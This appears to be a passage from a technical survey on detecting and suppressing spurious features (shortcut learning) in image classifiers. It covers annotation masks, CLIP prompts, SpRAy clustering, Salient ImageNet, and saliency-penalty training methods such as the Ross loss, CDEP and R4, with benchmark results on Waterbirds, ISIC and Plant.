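The most direct approach is to have people outline the relevant object in every training image. At one minute per outline, the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds take 80 hours, and the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet take more than 21,000. Boxes are quicker to draw but include some background. An ellipse that touches all four sides of its box leaves 21% of the box as background, and a bird with long legs leaves more. A penalty on saliency outside the box doesn't affect this background.

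An outline of the bird excludes every shortcut outside the bird, including those nobody has thought of. Labelling each image for a suspected shortcut, such as water, takes somewhat less work, but someone must know the shortcut in advance. However, outlines don't exclude shortcuts inside the object. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that estimates people's ages from data in which age is linked to race. No outline can separate age from race, and the same problem arises with gender in CelebA.

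### Automatic masks and text prompts

A segmentation network can draw the outlines instead, as in Roder and Schweighofer. This saves most of the labour, but someone still has to decide that the bird is the relevant object.

Petryk and colleagues' method, GALS, needs only a short description of the task. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to give matching pictures and sentences high similarity scores. For Waterbirds, the prompts are "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". GALS computes a Grad-CAM map of the similarity score for each prompt, averages the two maps, enlarges the resulting 7 × 7 grid to the size of the image and rescales it to values between 0 and 1. If $A$ is the result, $1-A$ serves as a soft annotation mask for the irrelevant pixels, and a saliency penalty discourages the classifier from relying on them.

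CLIP's maps can improve a classifier even when CLIP itself does poorly at the task. Without further training, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 43.5%, but its maps raised that of an ordinary classifier from 73.1% to 76.5%. On a harder version, in which the background matches the label in every training image, they raised it from 34.3% to 56.7%.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that CLIP has learned shortcuts of its own, and a prompt that names the class, such as "waterbird", may introduce them. "Bird" is a better prompt because it names a *superclass*, a broader category that covers all the classes in the task. It applies equally to every image, so it gives CLIP no information that would distinguish one label from another. Liu and colleagues also avoid prompts such as "not a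 bird", because CLIP handles negation badly. Instead, like GALS, their method treats whatever lies outside the map for "bird" as spurious.

When a prompt fails, CLIP's map can miss the bird, not just misplace its outline, and the penalty then falls on the bird itself. Petryk and colleagues show such cases from Waterbirds and a data set of meat dishes, in which the trained classifier still used the distracting background. They also expect trouble with more complicated prompts, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table".

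*Learning to Look* (2025) uses a newer model, WeCLIP+, which accepts prompts for the background as well as the object. The developer can enlarge the maps to cover the whole object or reduce them to its edges, though the unmodified maps often worked well enough. A developer who reduces a map to edges is also deciding what is spurious, because the classifier is then trained to use the object's outline and ignore what lies inside.

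### Clustering saliency maps for a person to inspect

Masks and prompts require someone to know where the relevant object is, but not what the model is doing wrong. Clustering starts from the model's behaviour instead. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known clustering method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

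SpRAy computes a saliency map for every image of a class using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to each unit's contribution, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. SpRAy then shrinks the maps to a common size and links each one to the maps most similar to it, forming a graph. The graph's eigenvalues indicate how many well-separated clusters there are. A person looks at a few examples from each cluster and decides whether the classifier's shared strategy for them is legitimate.

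One classifier's saliency maps for pictures of horses fell into four clusters. The maps in one cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two clusters highlighted a source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Clark and colleagues later found that maps of this kind highlight watermarks whether or not a model uses them, so the clusters alone would be weak evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and that adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

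SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. A second classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the images square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a follow-up from the same year, uses the same clusters to score how well separated each class's clusters are, so that a person knows which classes to inspect first.

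SpRAy did much worse in an independent test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used it to guess which images contained a known shortcut. Most of the data sets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with as few as ten in the smallest groups. The table gives the share of images that SpRAy labelled correctly in the groups where the shortcut does not hold.

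| Task | Shortcut | Correct labels in the rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Ovarian follicles, growing or not | size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |
| Smiling or not | how opaque a watermark is | 20% and 58% |
| Blond or not | gender | no usable labels |

Even these results required manual work and prior knowledge of the shortcut. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't know which shortcut to look for could get the same results.

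SpRAy can fail because it groups images by whatever differs most between their saliency maps, which need not be the most harmful shortcut. In one set of tissue images, the clusters separated pictures with a black bar from those without, although the intended shortcut was the colour cast of each hospital's images. The bar appeared in only one class, so it may well have been a shortcut too. In the hair colour task, the clusters often followed the background colour. More images in the rare groups would probably help, but a hospital may have only ten.

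In another method Delzer and Bender tested, a generative model changes each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the edit altered something the classifier should ignore. This can work for features such as gender that no mask can isolate. With four edits per image, a set of 1,000 images would need 4,000 judgements. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data made the judgements, so the results don't show how well or how quickly people would make them.

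### Labelling internal units: Salient ImageNet

People can also judge the units inside a network and then use each unit to label many images. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this in *Salient ImageNet* for 232 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen from those that existing models classified most and least accurately. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the units of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.

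The last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi ranked them by their average contribution to the class score. If $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ over images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that unit to the class, the importance is

$$I_{ij}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{ij}.$$

The study kept the top five units for each class, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit. Five crowd workers reviewed each pair. They saw a description of the class and the five images that activated the unit most, along with heatmaps and altered versions of the images that strengthened whatever the unit detects. The altered images help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered image showed that the unit detected the wires. The workers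 then judged whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

Singla and Feizi labelled a feature spurious for a class when a majority of annotators judged it to be outside the main object. This gave 160 spurious class-feature pairs across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

For each pair, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 images of the class that activated the unit most and used the unit's activation map on each as a soft mask. Some of these sets overlap, so together they contain 52,521 distinct images. To check the masks, workers compared the five strongest and five weakest activations among the 65. They agreed that both groups showed the same thing for 152 of the 160 spurious features. The process took about 6,600 judgements, far fewer than outlining the features in every image would have required.

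Researchers can use the masks to test other models by adding noise to one region at a time. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, but noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

The workers decided whether a feature was part of the object, whereas the definition used so far depends on whether the feature would keep predicting the label under the conditions of use. Their rule can therefore count useful evidence as spurious. Singla and colleagues give the example of a match flame so bright that it hides the stick, which counts as spurious even though it is good evidence of a match. The rule can also count a colour or texture on the object as core when it is only common in the training pictures. Singla and Feizi note that the method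 may miss features such as gender that have no clear place in the image, and that the masks may cover only part of a feature. Looking at only five units per class probably misses some shortcuts too, since spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three.

Singla and colleagues later extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 pairs, 630 were spurious, and these covered 357 classes. A check on a larger set of images confirmed 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the masks are less reliable for the features a developer would want to suppress.

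Wang and colleagues used these labels to rank whole images. For an image $x$ of class $c$, let $\mathcal S(c)$ be the units labelled spurious for that class, $r_i(x)$ the activation of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. The *spuriosity* of the image is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}.$$

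An otter in the water has a high spuriosity and an otter on land a low one. The rare images without the spurious feature are therefore at the bottom of the ranking, and nobody has to label images one by one to find them. Because spuriosity is an average, opposite deviations can cancel out when a class has several shortcuts. An image two standard deviations above the mean on one unit and two below on another has a spuriosity of zero, the same as an image that is average on both.

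All these labels come from one adversarially trained network, and another model could use different features. Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of 89 models on images with high and low spuriosity, and found that the classes with large accuracy gaps were largely the same for every model. This suggests that the shortcuts depend more on the data than on the model, and that labels from one network are useful for others. In some classes, accuracy was higher on the low-spuriosity images, often because the images ranked highest for spuriosity were mislabeled or contained several objects.

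The method also works on small data sets. Wang and colleagues kept the units of a robust network already trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer. On Waterbirds, they found units that respond to the background. On CelebA, they found units that link hair colour to skin colour, a shortcut other than gender.

### Methods with no annotator

Some methods have no masks, prompts or crowd workers, and treat whatever the model learns first as spurious. *Just Train Twice*, for example, treats a first model's errors as exceptions to the shortcut. This works only if the features learned by some early point in training are shortcuts and the model learns the core feature later. In the simple model described earlier, that order requires $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$, the condition for the shortcut to grow faster at the start. MaskTune relies on a related assumption, that the features with the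 highest saliency after training are spurious. It hides the most salient part of each training image and then trains the model further.

Neither assumption follows from the definition of a spurious feature, which concerns what happens when conditions change. Both are likely to fail in an experiment by Petryk and colleagues, who used the version of Waterbirds in which background and label always match. They kept the training set the same but changed the task from classifying the bird to classifying the background. An ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 72.9% on the background task, compared with 34.3% on the bird task. The background is still the easier feature, but it is now the core feature, so a method that suppresses the easiest or most salient feature would make this classifier worse.

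A complex shortcut can also do harm. Delzer and Bender describe hair colour as relatively simple and gender as the most complex shortcut they tested, yet their uncorrected hair colour classifiers had worst-group accuracies of only about 40%.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from the idea that a network classifies most images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes those predictions more fragile. At the end of training, the method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. This takes two forward passes per image and no saliency map. The paper tests the method on Waterbirds.

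| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method found 169 of the 240 exceptions, but it also flagged 293 ordinary images, so only 36.6% of the flagged images were exceptions. Kumar still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% by splitting each class into flagged and unflagged images and retraining with equal weight on each part. Using the true group labels instead gave 85.8%.

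These figures come from one data set and one training run. Blur also suits Waterbirds particularly well, because a forest or a lake is still recognisable after blurring and a beak may not be. If the shortcut were a small hospital tag, blurring would erase it, and the predictions most likely to change would be those for ordinary images with the tag. The method needs no threshold, but its user still has to choose a type and strength of blur that leaves the shortcut intact.

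### Why the training data cannot settle the question

Even with better scores, deciding which features are spurious would require an assumption. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which every training image shows either a waterbird on water, with label 0, or a landbird on land, with label 1. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds and core if the task is to classify backgrounds, but the images and labels are the same in both cases.

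Both tasks have the same images and labels, so any score that a program computes from them is the same for both, apart from random variation between runs. This applies to gradient maps, the order in which a network learns features and the effect of blurring. If the program marks the background as spurious, it is right for the first task and wrong for the second.

The score may well distinguish backgrounds from birds, because backgrounds are larger and easier to learn. But it will do so in the same way whichever task the developer has in mind.

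The argument still holds when neither feature predicts the label perfectly. If the bird and the background each matched the label in 95% of the images, the training data would still be compatible with either one being core. In the standard version of Waterbirds, the species always matches the label and the background matches it 95% of the time. Concluding from this that the species is the core feature requires assuming that the better predictor is core. That assumption could fail if annotators labelled hard-to-see birds by their surroundings, because the background could then predict the labels better than the species does.

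*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved a related result for data from several environments, such as different hospitals, when nobody has recorded which environment each example came from. Without further assumptions or information, no method can reliably learn the features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) derives a minimal set of assumptions for the same problem with graphs, such as molecules.

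When two features predict the label equally well, a description of the task can be used to decide which one is spurious. Petryk and colleagues showed this on the version of Waterbirds where bird and background always match. With prompts about birds, GALS improved the classification of birds, as described above. With prompts such as "a photo of a landscape" and the same training images and labels, it raised the worst-group accuracy for backgrounds from 72.9% to 80.2%. Masks and crowd workers' answers provide the same kind of information in more detail.

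Examples in which the features disagree can also show which feature is spurious. A single correctly labelled picture of a waterbird on land shows that the background does not define the label. But ERM makes poor use of these exceptions in Waterbirds, so benefiting from them usually requires group labels or a balanced set. Data from a second environment can also help if the shortcut is less strongly linked to the label there and the developer knows which examples come from it.

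The word "bird" can't be used to choose between two features of the bird itself, such as its white feathers and the shape of its beak. Liu and colleagues recommend using both features in that case. They analysed a simplified linear model in which two features are strongly correlated in training and uncorrelated in testing. If it is known which feature determines the label, the best strategy is to discard the other one. Otherwise, relying on both gives a better worst-case result than relying on only one.

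## Penalising saliency on irrelevant features during training

Once someone has marked the irrelevant parts of each training image, a developer can add a term to the training loss that grows with the model's saliency in those parts. The classifier still receives the whole image, but training now reduces its sensitivity to the lake as well as its errors. Whether this *saliency penalty* removes the shortcut depends on what low saliency on the training images implies about the model's behaviour on other images.

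### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the best-known saliency penalty, which uses input gradients. Let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The annotation mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss is

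$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

The "right answers" term is the usual cross-entropy loss, to which each example adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The last term is *weight decay*, a common addition that keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small.

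The "right reasons" term takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input feature. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ restricts the penalty to features marked as irrelevant, and squaring makes it treat positive and negative gradients equally. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A model with two classes shows what this does. Suppose that the score is $z = w\cdot\text{core}+v\cdot\text{background}$ and the probability of "waterbird" is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, and that of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$, so the derivative of their sum is $1-2p$. If the mask covers the background, the penalty for one example is

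$$\lambda_1 v^2(1-2p)^2.$$

Training can lower the penalty by shrinking $v$, the weight on the background, as intended. But it can also lower the penalty by moving $p$ towards one half, which makes the model less confident regardless of which features it relies on.

If the penalty used the gradient of $p$ instead of the gradients of the log probabilities, the factor $1-2p$ would become $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.99$, the factor would fall from 0.98 in absolute value to 0.0099, so the penalty would almost vanish for confident predictions, even if $v$ were large. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice.

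They also considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features instead. But those gradients should often be small when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. It is easier to specify the gradient on an irrelevant feature, which should be zero.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by validation accuracy, because if the validation set contains the same shortcut, a model that uses it may score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" loss terms are about equally large, which meant $\lambda_1=1000$ in most of their experiments. Making it ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but with a much larger value the model did no better than guessing.

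### Decoy MNIST and the search for a second rule

To test the loss, Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They put a 4 × 4 pixel grey patch in a random corner of each image. In training, the patch for digit $y$ has the shade $255-25y$, so it is white for a 0 and dark grey for a 9. In the test images, the shade is random.

A small fully connected network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When Ross and colleagues marked the patches as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network. Averaged over thirty runs, the penalty raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%.

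Decoy MNIST is a favourable case because the patch is small, always sits in a corner and has an exact mask. But not every image needs a mask. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues used images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. Penalising the corners made the network use the top row instead, but this required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some masked examples, 50 masks were enough.

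Ross and colleagues also found the top-row rule without any masks. Their procedure, *find-another-explanation*, works as follows:

1. Train a model without a penalty.
2. Mark the input features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one, and treat them as irrelevant.
3. Train a new model with the penalty on those features.
4. Add the features with the largest gradients in the new model to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the gradient maps stop changing.

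On the coloured images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had low accuracy and noisy gradients, as expected when no other rule works. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy for ordinary digits, although some later models used the patches again.

A domain expert still has to decide which of the resulting models uses the right features, because the procedure would discard a core feature as readily as a shortcut.

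### Other saliency scores in the same loss

Later methods mostly still add a saliency penalty, multiplied by a constant, to the prediction loss, but they replace the input gradient with another saliency score. GradMask, which researchers have tested on X-rays alongside the Ross loss, penalises the gradient of the difference between two class scores at pixels outside an outline of the relevant tissue. Other methods penalise the part of a Grad-CAM map that falls on irrelevant regions. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses *expected gradients*, which average integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data instead of using a single baseline.

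Rieger and colleagues' method, CDEP, uses *contextual decomposition*. For a chosen group of pixels, contextual decomposition splits each layer's activations into a part that comes from the group and a part that comes from everything else. It carries both parts forward to the output, where they add up to the class scores. CDEP then penalises the group's contribution to those scores.

One reason for this choice is to save memory. The Ross loss contains a gradient, so the training program has to differentiate a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP avoids this by computing its score during the forward pass. It also lets a developer freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last few with few computing resources. However, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* points out that each type of layer needs its own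 rule for splitting activations, which makes CDEP hard or impossible to use with some networks.

CDEP can also penalise a shortcut that occupies the same pixels as the relevant feature. Rieger and colleagues coloured each digit according to its class and inverted the colours in the test set. A single pixel contains the colour but not the shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still far below the accuracy of a network that recognises shapes. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the Ross loss and reached 10.0%, the same as guessing, with expected gradients.

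Their main test used photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the 19,372 benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the 2,282 cancerous ones do. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "benign". Because the patches differ in colour from skin, a program could produce the masks automatically.

Rieger and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct. On test images without patches, the score was 0.56 for ordinary training, 0.61 for CDEP and 0.46 for the Ross loss. The comparison is not quite fair because they had too little memory to use larger batches or search more widely for good settings with the Ross loss. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59, nearly as good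 as CDEP.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) independently compared several of these methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They used Decoy MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothing instead of digits. They also tried arbitrary masks, which should not help, in place of the correct ones. The table shows the change in test accuracy from ordinary training, in percentage points.

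| Penalty | Digits, correct masks | Digits, arbitrary masks | Clothing, correct masks | Clothing, arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (Ross loss) | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |

With correct masks, the Ross loss restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without patches. With arbitrary masks, its gain almost disappeared, while CDEP kept most of its own. Much of CDEP's benefit in this experiment must therefore come from a general effect on training rather than from information about where the shortcut is. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP's reliability is in doubt.

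They also found that a penalty mainly reduces the particular saliency score it penalises. On the digits, the Ross loss cut the input-gradient score for saliency inside the patch from 23% to zero. The equivalent score fell only from 39% to 13% for Grad-CAM, and from 60% to 32% for LIME, which estimates saliency by switching parts of the image on and off. The network depended less on the patch by every measure, but the score used in training greatly overstated the improvement.

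On a collection of ISIC images, most of the penalties lowered saliency on the patches, but none improved overall test accuracy. Overall accuracy may not reflect a change on the benign images without patches.

### How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

An input gradient describes what happens when a feature changes slightly. Distribution shift can change it a lot, for example by removing a patch altogether. Suppose that $s$ measures the shortcut, with $s=0$ when it is absent and $s=1$ when it is fully present, and that the model's output depends on it through

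$$f(s)=3s^2-2s^3,\qquad f'(s)=6s(1-s).$$

If every training image has either $s=0$ or $s=1$, the gradient is zero on all of them, so the penalty is zero too. But the model depends completely on the shortcut, since its output moves from 0 to 1 when the shortcut appears. The penalty misses this because the output changes only at values of $s$ that don't occur in the training data.

Integrated gradients would detect this particular case, since with a baseline of $s=0$ the shortcut's saliency is 1.

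How much the output can change between two such points depends on how quickly the gradient itself can change. If the second derivative of $f$ is never larger than $M$ in size, the gradient can be at most $Ms$ after leaving $s=0$ and at most $M(1-s)$ before reaching $s=1$. The area under these two lines is $M/4$, so

$$|f(1)-f(0)|\le \frac{M}{4}.$$

The function above has $M=6$, which allows a change of up to 1.5. If a developer could force $M$ down to 0.4, the shortcut could change the output by at most 0.1. But common ways of smoothing a network, such as weight decay, act on all features at once, so they also limit how sharply the model can respond to a beak.

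*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a related theorem for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A parameter called the length scale determines how far an input must move before the output changes much. The theorem assumes that the derivative with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point, and gives a lower bound on how much the output changes when the shortcut moves by $\delta$. The bound is proportional to $\delta$ times the expected value of one over the squared length scale, so making it small requires a long length scale, which means a very smooth function.

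The proof uses some approximations, so the theorem is better treated as support for the general argument than as a source of exact limits for real networks. Heo and colleagues also analysed two-layer networks and found that, even when the gradients on irrelevant features are zero at every training point, the change in output can grow with the squared size of the network's weights. Weight decay is therefore much more important than its place at the end of the Ross loss suggests.

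They illustrate the problem with points on a plane, where the horizontal position determines the class and the vertical position is irrelevant. With the Ross loss and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical at every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it.

The penalty can still work, as it did on Decoy MNIST. Each digit there has a single shade in training, so a network could in principle satisfy the penalty and still use the shade, by being flat at all ten shades and changing between them. Ordinary training evidently doesn't always find such a function, but the penalty doesn't rule it out.

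Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, raise a different objection, that the prediction loss and the penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so the updates nearly cancel and training stalls. They trained 30 networks per setting on small datasets of simple shapes and of two similar bird species, and the Ross loss rarely did better than ordinary training. In one test, networks trained on 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats had to apply the same rule to triangles and circles. Accuracy was 84.6% without the penalty and 82.2% with it.

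That experiment measured how well networks learn a rule from few images, not what happens when a shortcut stops working. Some conflict is also intended, since the penalty should oppose the prediction loss when using the shortcut lowers that loss. The conflict becomes a problem if the network cannot reduce one term without increasing the other.

### Training on perturbed irrelevant features

Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant features during training and requiring the model to give the same answer. If $m_n$ is the mask for example $n$, they minimise

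$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\gamma\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $\epsilon$ changes only the masked pixels, each by at most $\kappa$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. In the example with $f(s)$, a perturbation of size 1 turns $s=0$ into $s=1$ and reveals the change in output that the gradient did not show. A perturbation of 0.1 would change the output by only 0.028, so $\kappa$ has to be large enough for the perturbation to resemble the shift the developer expects.

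Finding the worst perturbation exactly is usually too hard, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random noise in the masked region. The second, an adversarial version, takes seven steps towards the perturbation that increases the loss most. The third uses *interval bound propagation*, which gives each masked pixel a range of values and calculates the range that each later layer can produce. The model is then trained on the worst class scores within the final range. These ranges become very wide in large networks, so Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for small ones.

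Perturbation has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose that a linear model has to predict a number $y$ from $D$ irrelevant features, each exactly equal to $y$ in training, and one core feature, equal to $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Adding random noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant features turns each of them into an imprecise measurement of $y$. The best linear predictor weights each measurement by one over its variance, so the weights are

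$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{K}{K+D},\qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{K+D}\ \text{each}.$$

With $K=4$ and $D=96$, the core feature gets a weight of 0.04 and each irrelevant feature gets 0.01, so the irrelevant features together still have a weight of 0.96. Noise makes each copy of the shortcut unreliable, but the model can recover the shortcut almost perfectly by averaging all 96. This could realistically happen with images, where a background covers thousands of pixels that carry much the same information.

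Adversarial perturbations should work better than independent noise, because their effects on different features need not cancel out. In this example, independent noise typically moves the irrelevant part of the prediction by about 0.1, while raising all 96 features by 1 moves it by 0.96. But in a deep network, the search for the worst perturbation can fail, and it becomes harder as the number of irrelevant pixels grows.

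Heo and colleagues therefore combined perturbation with the Ross loss, which penalises every irrelevant pixel directly. They tested the combination on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst digit.

| Method | Worst-digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5% |
| Random perturbation | 19.5% |
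| Ross loss | 46.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 51.4% |
| Adversarial perturbation and Ross loss | 95.8% |

The gradients suggest why the two methods work so well together. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the Ross loss and 6.7 with interval bounds, but its ratio to the gradient on the rest of the image was 0.26 with the Ross loss and only 0.05 with interval bounds. The Ross loss had made the network less sensitive to everything, including the digit, while interval bounds had kept it sensitive to the digit but left some dependence on the decoy.

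Integrated gradients would have detected the shortcut in the one-variable example, but a penalty on them reached only 17.6% on this data set. A score that can detect a shortcut in principle does not necessarily work as a training penalty.

### Penalising the gradient over a whole neighbourhood

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to nearby inputs as well as the training images. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), uses the loss

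$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2.$$

The maximum covers all changes $\xi$ to the irrelevant features up to size $\varepsilon$. For $f(s)=3s^2-2s^3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the search reaches $s=0.5$, where the gradient is 1.5. A model that depends on the irrelevant features can therefore no longer avoid the penalty by being flat at the training points.

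A small value of this penalty also limits how much the output can change. If the gradient on the irrelevant features is at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, then a change of size $\varepsilon$ to those features within it alters the output by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound. The guarantee does not cover changes larger than $\varepsilon$, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ matters here as $\kappa$ does in perturbation training.

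Computing the maximum exactly is again intractable, and R4 comes in three versions:

- **Sampled:** the program tries random changes to the irrelevant features and uses the largest value it finds. This is simple and works with large networks, but it can miss the maximum.
- **Adversarial:** the program changes the irrelevant features step by step in the direction that alters the gradient most. It usually searches more effectively than random sampling, but it can also miss the maximum.
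- **Certified:** interval arithmetic gives upper and lower limits for every entry of the gradient across the whole neighbourhood. The result is never below the true maximum, but in large networks it may be so far above it that it is useless.

The formulas for the sampled and certified versions measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. If a model's output rises linearly with the shortcut, its gradient is constant and this change is zero, even though the model relies on the shortcut. The penalty in these versions should therefore also include the gradient at the training image itself.

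Ghitu and colleagues extended the approach to text with Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Every positive training review begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review contains one of the two words, chosen at random and inserted at a random position. A word can't change by a small amount, so the method replaces it with other words from a list of suspected shortcuts and penalises the gradient with respect to the word's internal representation.

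With BERT, a pretrained language model, worst-group accuracy was 0.1% for ERM, 64.7% for the Ross loss, 74.0% for sampled R4 and 83.0% for adversarial R4. The standard deviation across runs was 19.7 points for the Ross loss and 12.3 for adversarial R4, so R4 is probably better here, but how much better is uncertain. Ghitu and colleagues report no certified result for BERT.

### Results on skin lesions and plant leaves

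Both papers tested their methods on ISIC and on Plant, a set of leaf images to be classified as healthy or diseased. In Plant, the shortcut is the nutrient medium behind the leaf. For the test, Heo and colleagues replaced the background with its average colour, so the score measures how well a network classifies leaves without the shortcut. The worst group in Plant is the class with the lower accuracy. The ISIC groups are benign images with a patch, benign images without one, and cancerous images.

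The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | ISIC, Heo and colleagues | ISIC, Ghitu and colleagues | Plant, Heo and colleagues | Plant, Ghitu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Ross loss | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Ross loss with SmoothGrad | – | 64.6 ± 10.5 | – | 61.9 ± 24.5 |
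| CDEP | 60.9 ± 3.0 | – | 54.2 ± 24.7 | – |
| Random perturbation | 55.2 ± 6.6 | – | 64.5 ± 0.3 | – |
| Adversarial perturbation | 64.4 ± 4.3 | – | 78.5 ± 0.3 | – |
| Interval bounds | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation and Ross loss | 67.5 ± 1.1 | – | 76.7 ± 2.8 | – |
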